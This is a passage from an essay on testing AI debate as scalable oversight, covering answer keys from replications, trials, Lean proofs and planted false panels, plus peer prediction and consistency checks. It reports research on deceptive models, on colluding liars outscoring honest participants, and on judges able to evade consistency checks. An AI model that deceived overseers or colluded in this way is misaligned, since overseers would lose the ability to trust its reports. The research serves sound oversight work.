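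Researchers who score a debate judge against replication results would have to compare the judge with a surprisingly accurate formula. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates the chance of a successful replication from the original p-value alone. A p-value measures how often chance would produce a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. Even for a p-value of 0.01, the estimated chance of replication is only 40%. These estimates had a lower average squared error than prediction markets, in which people bet on whether each study will replicate. A judge who looked up the p-value and ignored the debate might therefore score very well, so a good score would be little evidence about the arguments unless it beat the formula's.

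The replication can be wrong too. Suppose half of 100 published findings are real, and each replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. The replications will miss about five of the 50 real effects and wrongly confirm about one of the other 50 findings, so roughly 6% of the labels will be wrong. These chance errors favour neither the judge nor the experts. Repeating a flawed method is more dangerous. A second team that expected droplets could have repeated the early Chinese study of COVID-19 cases and again recorded no airborne transmission.

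Reanalysing the original data is quicker. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had language models do this for 180 published studies and compared the results with the original findings. They concluded that models can support such audits but not replace expert judgment. Such a reanalysis could settle a debate over whether a paper's data support its claim, but not over whether the claim is true of anyone outside the study.

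Ashokkumar and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that models can also predict the results of social science experiments before anyone has published them. This helps debate in one respect, because the debaters may know something the judge doesn't. But if a model's own predictions are usually right, a judge could do well by believing them without any debate. Researchers would need to include a condition in which the judge sees only the model's prediction.

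AI research would be a convenient place to start. Two debaters could argue over which of two training methods will produce the more accurate model, AI specialists could record their own predictions, and researchers could then run both methods. Small experiments like this need computing time rather than patients. However, few members of the public have opinions about training methods, so the test would reveal little about judges with strong prior beliefs.

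A single published finding is also not an expert consensus. Trials of established medical practices come closer to testing one. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted reversals in 24.1% of such trials in three leading journals. At that rate, debates on about 250 unfinished trials would include the 60 or so expert errors needed to measure how often debate catches them. If experts were wrong about one claim in twenty, it would take 1,200 claims. The 24.1% rate probably overstates how often a consensus is wrong, so more than 250 trials would probably be needed. The researchers should survey specialists about each practice before the results arrive.

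This is probably the best available test for medical claims. The trials are already under way with outside funding, so the debate team would pay only for the debates and the survey. The team would have to wait years for some of the results, and by then its debaters would be out of date. No trial can settle a dispute about a single past event, or one for which the necessary experiment would be unethical.

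### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, an answer can be certain even though no expert held it beforehand. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians "had generally believed" the conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

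If that description is right, a judge who rejected the conjecture in April 2026 would have been right and the experts wrong. But Quanta published that description after the disproof. To call the belief an overturned consensus, researchers would want a record of it from before the disproof, ideally one with probabilities. Such records exist for some problems. In 2018, the computer scientist Ryan Williams published estimated likelihoods for several open questions, including a 20% chance that P = NP, which would mean that every puzzle whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. The blog Computational Complexity (2018) called that figure nearly 20 points too high. A reply on Stack Exchange notes Williams's warning that the numbers were "nothing too rigorous". Establishing a consensus takes more than one person's estimates, but a yearly survey of a few dozen specialists could do it.

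Experts may have no consensus on an unsolved problem. AI resolved the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote that mathematicians had been unable to prove or refute it since 1939, but that alone doesn't show which answer most of them expected.

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which AI refuted in October 2026, shows how hard it can be to infer belief from behaviour. It concerns a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names positions for up to three switches, and at least one of those switches must be in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Trying all the settings takes about 2<sup>n</sup> steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that although cleverer methods exist, none can avoid exponential growth. Formally, for some constant ε > 0, no method always finishes within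 about 2<sup>εn</sup> steps.

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) explain in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic finish in 2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup> steps. As n grows, that exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, so the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. Hundreds or even thousands of published results had assumed it. That shows researchers found it useful, but they could work out its consequences without being sure it was true.

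Labeling the hypothesis "false" also makes the experts look more wrong than they were. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's fastest version still tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The correct answer in a debate about whether the puzzle has a fast solution in practice would therefore have been the same before and after the refutation. Brunner and colleagues showed that many of the results that relied on ETH still hold, almost unchanged, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990.

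The ETH result is interesting for testing oversight mainly because the answer was certain before people could follow the argument. OpenAI had checked the proof with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. Impagliazzo and Paturi then helped to review the result, and Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable, according to *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report in *China Science Daily* (许, 2026). A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof, for which they had used ChatGPT extensively, according to *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

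In the weeks between, researchers could have given the unreadable proof to two debaters and asked a computer scientist to judge whether the hypothesis was true. The debater whose side the proof supported would have had to reduce it to points the judge could check. Few other sources provide reliable answers based on reasoning that the judges can't follow. The next such proof would provide another chance if the company holding it agreed to a debate before publication. Researchers would also have to include conjectures that turned out to be true, or judges could succeed by always answering that the conjecture is false.

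Computer checking also finds mistakes in arguments that experts have accepted. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to translate the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found were minor, such as misprints in tables, but they had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record.

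The most substantial problem involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, one of the results on which the classification depends. Its 1986 proof relied on an assertion to which Axiom found counterexamples (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*). Axiom then proved the theorem another way, so experts had been right that it was true, even though they were wrong about a step in the proof.

A judge who trusted the experts could correctly answer whether the theorem is true, but would wrongly answer that the 1986 assertion holds. Researchers could build a debate test from steps like that assertion, mixed with sound steps from the same papers. One debater would defend the step as published, and the other would try to explain the counterexample to someone with general mathematical training.

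Ordinary papers may supply more cases. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes how a mathematician used AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, including one that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, and all five were real. With so few cases, though, the AI's true success rate when it disagrees with the literature could plausibly be as low as 48%. Nobody knows how many mistakes it missed in the other papers.

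A Lean check guarantees only the statement written in the code, so whoever builds the answer key must check that this statement matches the question debated. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it lets all the numbers be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of 290 recent OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. Checking the match can take a lot of work. For the classification, the essential definitions alone run to about 5,600 lines.

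No proof can settle a claim about vaccines or the climate. Lean could check a calculation in such a debate, but not the measurements used in the calculation.

### A panel that researchers know is wrong

Researchers can fully control the correct answer if they make it up, as they did in the hidden-text experiments with stories that only the debaters could read. Those experiments had no experts for the judge to defer to. Adding experts who are wrong would show whether a debate can lead a judge to overrule them.

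Several teams have already tested how AI models respond to a planted consensus. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), models answered questions designed to attract common misconceptions, sometimes after seeing answers from other models. A classifier then rated from 0 to 1 how far each answer endorsed a falsehood:

| Answers the model saw first | No authority label | With authority label |
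|---|---|---|
| None | 0.142 | – |
| All correct | 0.092 | 0.089 |
| Mixed | 0.178 | 0.171 |
| All wrong | 0.255 | 0.397 |

The authority label made almost no difference when the other answers were correct or mixed. When they were unanimous and wrong, it raised endorsement of falsehoods by more than half. If an expert consensus were wrong, an overseer would likewise face a panel that was unanimous, authoritative and mistaken.

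Other experiments show how to separate the causes. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) keeps the evidence fixed and changes only whether an objection comes from an "expert" or from nobody in particular, which separates the effect of the label from a model's tendency to change its answer whenever someone objects. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compares unanimous answers from experts, friends and other models, and *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) adds endorsements from people at four levels of expertise. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) varies the number of peers who agree and counts harmful answer changes separately from helpful ones.

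No published study appears to have combined a planted false consensus with a debate, so this design is a proposal. Researchers write a fictional hospital file. Its early pages report that six patients developed a rash soon after starting a new drug. A nurse's note near the end shows that all six rashes began before the first dose. Five simulated specialists read only the early pages, and each concludes that the drug caused the rash.

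The judge reads the five opinions and gives a probability that the drug was responsible. Two debaters who have read the whole file then argue, one defending the panel and one opposing it. Software checks their quotations. After the debate, the judge gives a second probability. In other files, the later pages support the panel, and the judge should accept its conclusion.

The panel has to be right most of the time, or judges will learn to vote against it. If it were wrong in 20% of 300 files, it would make 60 errors. A debate that caught 36 of them (60%) would improve on the panel if it overturned fewer than 36 of the panel's 240 correct answers (15%).

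Two comparisons would help explain the result. Some judges would read the debate without the panel's opinions, which would show how much those opinions held the other judges back. Others would read the debate with the same opinions attributed to members of the public. If judges overruled the public far more often than the specialists on identical evidence, the label would explain the difference.

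The researchers could also vary whether the judge learns that all five specialists read the same pages. Opinions that share a source are worth less than they seem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which meant that the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The standard formula for n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ gives the same figure:

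n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

If all five specialists always make the same mistakes, ρ is 1 and their five opinions give no more information than one opinion would. A skilled debater would point this out, and a good judge would lower their confidence in the panel even before seeing the nurse's note.

The obvious weakness is that people have no history with an invented panel. A judge loses nothing by overruling five fictional specialists, whereas the patient with the antibiotic may have trusted her doctor for twenty years. The nurse's note also makes the refutation unusually easy. Real evidence against a consensus tends to be scattered across many studies, each with its own flaws. The researchers could make the files harder by spreading the refutation over several pages and adding records that seem to support the panel, but they would then have to make sure each file still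 had only one reasonable answer.

### Choosing between them

| Source of the answer | Certainty | Delay | Cost | Likeness to public controversies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future events | High if the question is clearly worded | Days to decades | Low, apart from the wait | Moderate, because few disputes come with a date |
| New experiments and replications | Fairly high, unless the method is flawed | Days for some AI research, years for trials | High, unless somebody else is running the experiment | High in medicine and social science |
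| Computer-checked proofs | Almost complete for the statement in the code | None once a proof exists | Moderate, mostly for matching the statement to the question | Very low |
| Invented texts with a planted panel | Complete if the text is unambiguous | None | Low | Low, though researchers can copy the structure of a real dispute |

The planted panel is the sensible place to begin because a team could run it in a few weeks and a failure would be informative. If judges can't overrule five invented specialists when a verified quotation refutes them, they are unlikely to overrule real specialists on messier evidence. Success would justify waiting longer for debates on medical trials, which are much closer to the patient's question and would show whether the result holds with real experts.

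These methods all fail for some of the best-known controversies, such as whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident. That question concerns a single past event that no trial can repeat, and no scheduled announcement will settle it. A fictional outbreak would show only how judges handle fiction. New documents might turn up, but a researcher assessing a debate about the question now would have no answer to score it against.

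## What can be measured when nobody knows the answer?

Unlike the agent score difference, some ways of assessing verdicts need no answer key, but each depends on an assumption instead.

### Specialists who know only what is wrong

A cardiologist may not know what is making a patient ill but can be sure it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial knowledge to estimate accuracy.

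Suppose a judge has to choose among K diagnoses after a debate, and each diagnosis belongs to a different medical specialty. The researchers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask only whether the illness is in that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers know the correct diagnosis. If the specialist says no, the researchers can rule out the diagnosis from that field and check whether the judge chose it.

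Call the judge's accuracy A, and let h be the share of ruled-out options that the judge had chosen. A judge who is right never chooses a ruled-out option. A judge who is wrong has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and each of these is equally likely to be the one ruled out, because the researchers picked the specialist at random. So:

h = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

Rearranging gives the accuracy:

A = 1 − (K − 1)h

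With four options and a rate of 10%, the judge's accuracy is 70%. The specialists caught a third of the judge's mistakes.

It is essential that the specialist is chosen at random. If specialists volunteered to rule out whatever looked most absurd, judges would rarely have chosen those options, and the formula would greatly overstate the judges' accuracy.

A ruled-out option also carries less information than a full answer. At 70% accuracy with four options, researchers need almost four times as many ruled-out options as full answers to get an equally precise estimate. With that adjustment, Yin and colleagues' accuracy estimates for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, were fairly close to its scores against complete answer keys. They estimated 75.7% on a broad set of difficult exam questions (78.0% by the key), 90.6% on medical licensing questions (92.7%) and 63.7% on graduate-level science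 (59.5%). They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat seven designed by hand, including one in which several models discuss the question.

However, the researchers generated the ruled-out options from the known answers instead of asking specialists, so the experiments confirm the arithmetic but don't show that real specialists would rule out the right options. The estimate is sensitive to specialists' mistakes. If 5% of the ruled-out options were correct, a judge who was right 70% of the time would appear to be right only 61% of the time.

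The method also can't help with the true-or-false claims in most debate studies, because anyone who can rule out "true" already knows the answer is "false". It suits questions with several possible answers that fall under different specialties, such as a difficult diagnosis.

### When the majority is wrong

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) reports a survey that asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting answers by confidence didn't help, because people who said yes and people who said no were about equally confident. But those who said yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered.

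The researchers therefore asked each person to predict how others would vote, and chose the answer that was more popular than people had predicted. They called this answer "surprisingly popular".

The same could happen with the antibiotic. Suppose 100 doctors vote on whether the patient needs more than five days of treatment. Seventy say yes, and on average they predict that 95% of doctors will say yes. The other 30 have read a new trial and say no, but they know that few colleagues have seen it, so they predict that 80% will say yes.

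| Answer | Average prediction | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| More than five days | 90.5% | 70% |
| Five days are enough | 9.5% | 30% |

"Five days are enough" loses the vote but gets three times as much support as the doctors expected, so it is the surprisingly popular answer.

To see why this might work, suppose people know that 90% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. They don't know which is the case, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual vote will be close to 60%, below the average prediction. The method assumes people have a realistic idea of how opinion would divide in each case. The economist Aurelien Baillon pointed out in MIT's account of the research that if everyone guesses a 50–50 split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.

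Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The questions included 80 images of skin lesions that dermatologists classified as benign or malignant. The reduction in errors was 48% for state capitals and 14% for general knowledge. Prelec and colleagues recommend the method for disputes that no future event will settle, such as historical ones. The origin of the pandemic would be one such dispute. They also warn that the method can only find the best answer given what the participants know, and that answer will be wrong if their evidence is misleading.

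Choosing the surprisingly popular answer has not worked reliably with AI models. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, collected 125 answers to each question from five open models and combined them in several ways, including majority votes, votes weighted by confidence and surprisingly popular answers. None was consistently better than a single answer. On a small set of expert-level questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The surprisingly popular method needs a minority who know the truth and expect to be outvoted, and groups of models rarely contain one. The models were better at predicting one another's answers than at finding the correct one.

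Human judges may be more promising, since they differ more in what they know. Researchers could try the method by asking each judge to predict how the others will vote, which would add one question to each session.

### Finding the better expert without knowing the subject

Predictions can also help a layperson decide which of two experts to trust. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied this idea, called peer prediction, to language models. In a talk about the work, Qiu and colleagues illustrated it with a problem from the 1982 SAT, a US college entrance exam: A small circle rolls once around the outside of a circle three times as wide. How many times does the small circle rotate?

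A small circle rolling around a circle with three times its radius rotates four times. The obvious answer is three, but travelling around the large circle adds a rotation. Suppose Alice answers four and predicts that Bob will answer three, while Bob answers three and predicts that Alice will too. Alice ranks higher because only her prediction was correct. A layperson could rank them this way without solving the problem. The exam's answer key would have ranked Bob higher, because the person who set the question also got it wrong.

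The full method doesn't ask the experts for predictions. Another model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability that Bob will give a particular answer, first without any help and then after reading Alice's answer and reasoning. Alice's score is the improvement:

log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's) − log P(Bob's answer)

If Alice's answer raises the probability of what Bob actually wrote from 20% to 50%, Alice scores ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. This method rests on the hope that someone who understands a problem well can also reveal where others will go wrong.

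In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores as the reward. It recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. When the participants were much larger than the model assessing them, peer prediction also identified deceptive answers better than direct grading by the small model, which makes it attractive for overseeing systems that exceed experts.

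The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy varied widely by subject. It was about 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with better scores tended to be less accurate. Public controversies often depend on general knowledge, so the negative correlation there is a serious weakness.

Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is a stable strategy if all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers are related, and approximately stable if the group is large and diverse enough. Stable here means only that no participant gains by being the only one to lie. In one test with four participants, liars scored better than honest participants when two or more of the four lied. A smaller predicting model was less vulnerable to this, but the researchers still consider collusion an unsolved problem. The proof also doesn't show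 that honest answers are true, since a participant can sincerely report a mistaken belief.

### Verdicts that cannot all be true

Researchers can look for contradictions in an AI system's verdicts, which show that something is wrong even when nobody knows the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that an AI judge denied a defendant bail but granted it when the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

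The simplest check is to hold one debate on a claim and another on its negation. Suppose 70% of one group of judges accept "five days are enough" and 70% of another group accept "five days are not enough". Whichever statement is true, 30% of one group and 70% of the other are wrong, so half of all verdicts are wrong. The researchers could have been sure only that at least 30% were wrong if they had held just one of the debates.

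Probabilities allow a finer check. If a judge gives a claim a 70% chance and its negation 50%, someone could sell the judge a bet on each, for 70 cents and 50 cents, that pays $1 if it wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whichever is true, for a guaranteed profit of 20 cents. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) uses a more general form of this profit to measure how badly two forecasts conflict.

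Researchers can check linked claims in the same way. A judge who accepts that five days of the antibiotic are enough should also accept that seven are. All these checks work only if the claims are worded so that the logical connection holds, which is difficult with statements that are partly true.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculated how much two AI models' self-contradictions reveal about the errors they share. In their example, the models judge 100 pairs of opposite statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". Both models accept the false statement in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true one, so researchers can be certain of a shared error without knowing any arithmetic. In the other four, both models reject the true statement, so their verdicts are consistent and researchers can't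 distinguish them from correct ones without knowing the answers.

The researchers then tested 15 open models. On three datasets, typically 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. Using contradictions alone, the researchers could prove only that at least 2% to 11% were false. Training a judge to be consistent would make the check less useful, because the judge could learn to avoid contradictions without becoming more accurate.

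Disagreement between experts also limits how accurate they can all be. If two specialists disagree on 20 of 100 questions, at least one of them is wrong on each of those 20. Together they have made at least 20 errors, so they can't both be more than 90% accurate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this reasoning to build an alarm. A program checks every possible answer key and alerts the researchers if no key would put all the experts above a chosen level of accuracy.

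The alarm can't identify which expert is at fault, and it assumes that each question has a correct answer. If the experts agree on everything, the program can't rule out any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

### An error that everyone shares

Suppose five days of the antibiotic are enough, but every specialist believes the patient needs seven. The debaters and the judges have learned from the same guidelines and share that belief.

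| Method | What happens | What the researchers conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling out options | Specialists rule out five, ten and fourteen days, but never seven. | Judges who answer "seven" are always right. |
| Surprisingly popular answers | Everyone answers "seven" and expects almost everyone else to. | Seven days is the best answer. |
| Peer prediction | Everyone predicts everyone else correctly. | No expert is better than another. |
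| Consistency checks | Judges accept "seven days are necessary" and reject "five days are enough". | There is no contradiction to investigate. |

None of the methods detects the error, and a cleverer version wouldn't either. Suppose the specialists, debaters and judges would say exactly the same things whether five days are enough or seven are necessary. Any method that uses only what they say would then give the same result in both cases, so it would be wrong in one of them.

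AI models often make the same mistakes, though errors this widely shared may be rare among specialists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. Using models from different developers may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity and found that pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families.

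A few dissenters can change the result. Suppose five of the 100 doctors know that five days are enough, and the rest expect 99% of their colleagues to say seven. "Five days" is then surprisingly popular, because more doctors say it than the group predicted. Each dissenter would also outrank the doctors in the majority in the simple version of peer prediction, because the dissenters know what the majority thinks, while the majority doesn't expect the dissent. Ruling out options would still penalize a judge who answered "five days", because that method measures agreement with what the specialists would say.

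But five doctors with an absurd theory could produce the same numbers, because they too would know the standard view and their colleagues might underestimate how many of them there are. Prelec and colleagues, like Qiu and colleagues, exclude this possibility by assuming that people share background beliefs and reason correctly from what they have seen. These are strong assumptions for a public controversy, where people disagree partly because they trust different sources.

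With AI, researchers can also look for signs of error that don't appear in the answers. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on the internal activity of two models to find false claims that both accepted. Of the 10% of claims it rated most suspicious, 31% to 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of claims chosen at random. It did much worse on kinds of questions it hadn't seen in training. It also learned from labelled claims, so if experts had supplied the labels, it would have learned to treat their shared errors as true.

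Checking linked claims against each other offers a better chance of revealing a shared error, because people who share a false belief may also hold others that conflict with it. In 2020, a judge might have accepted that the coronavirus spread only through droplets and contact, that droplets fall within about a metre, and that people had caught it from someone several metres away without touching anything that person had touched. At least one of these beliefs must be false, even if every expert holds all three.

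The contradiction doesn't show which belief to give up. Defenders of the droplet theory could argue that the people infected at a distance may have touched something contaminated, and the WHO did suggest that contaminated surfaces could explain some indoor outbreaks. That would make the three beliefs consistent again without making the droplet theory true. Researchers would need an independent test to settle the matter, such as an experiment in which the virus could reach people only through the air.
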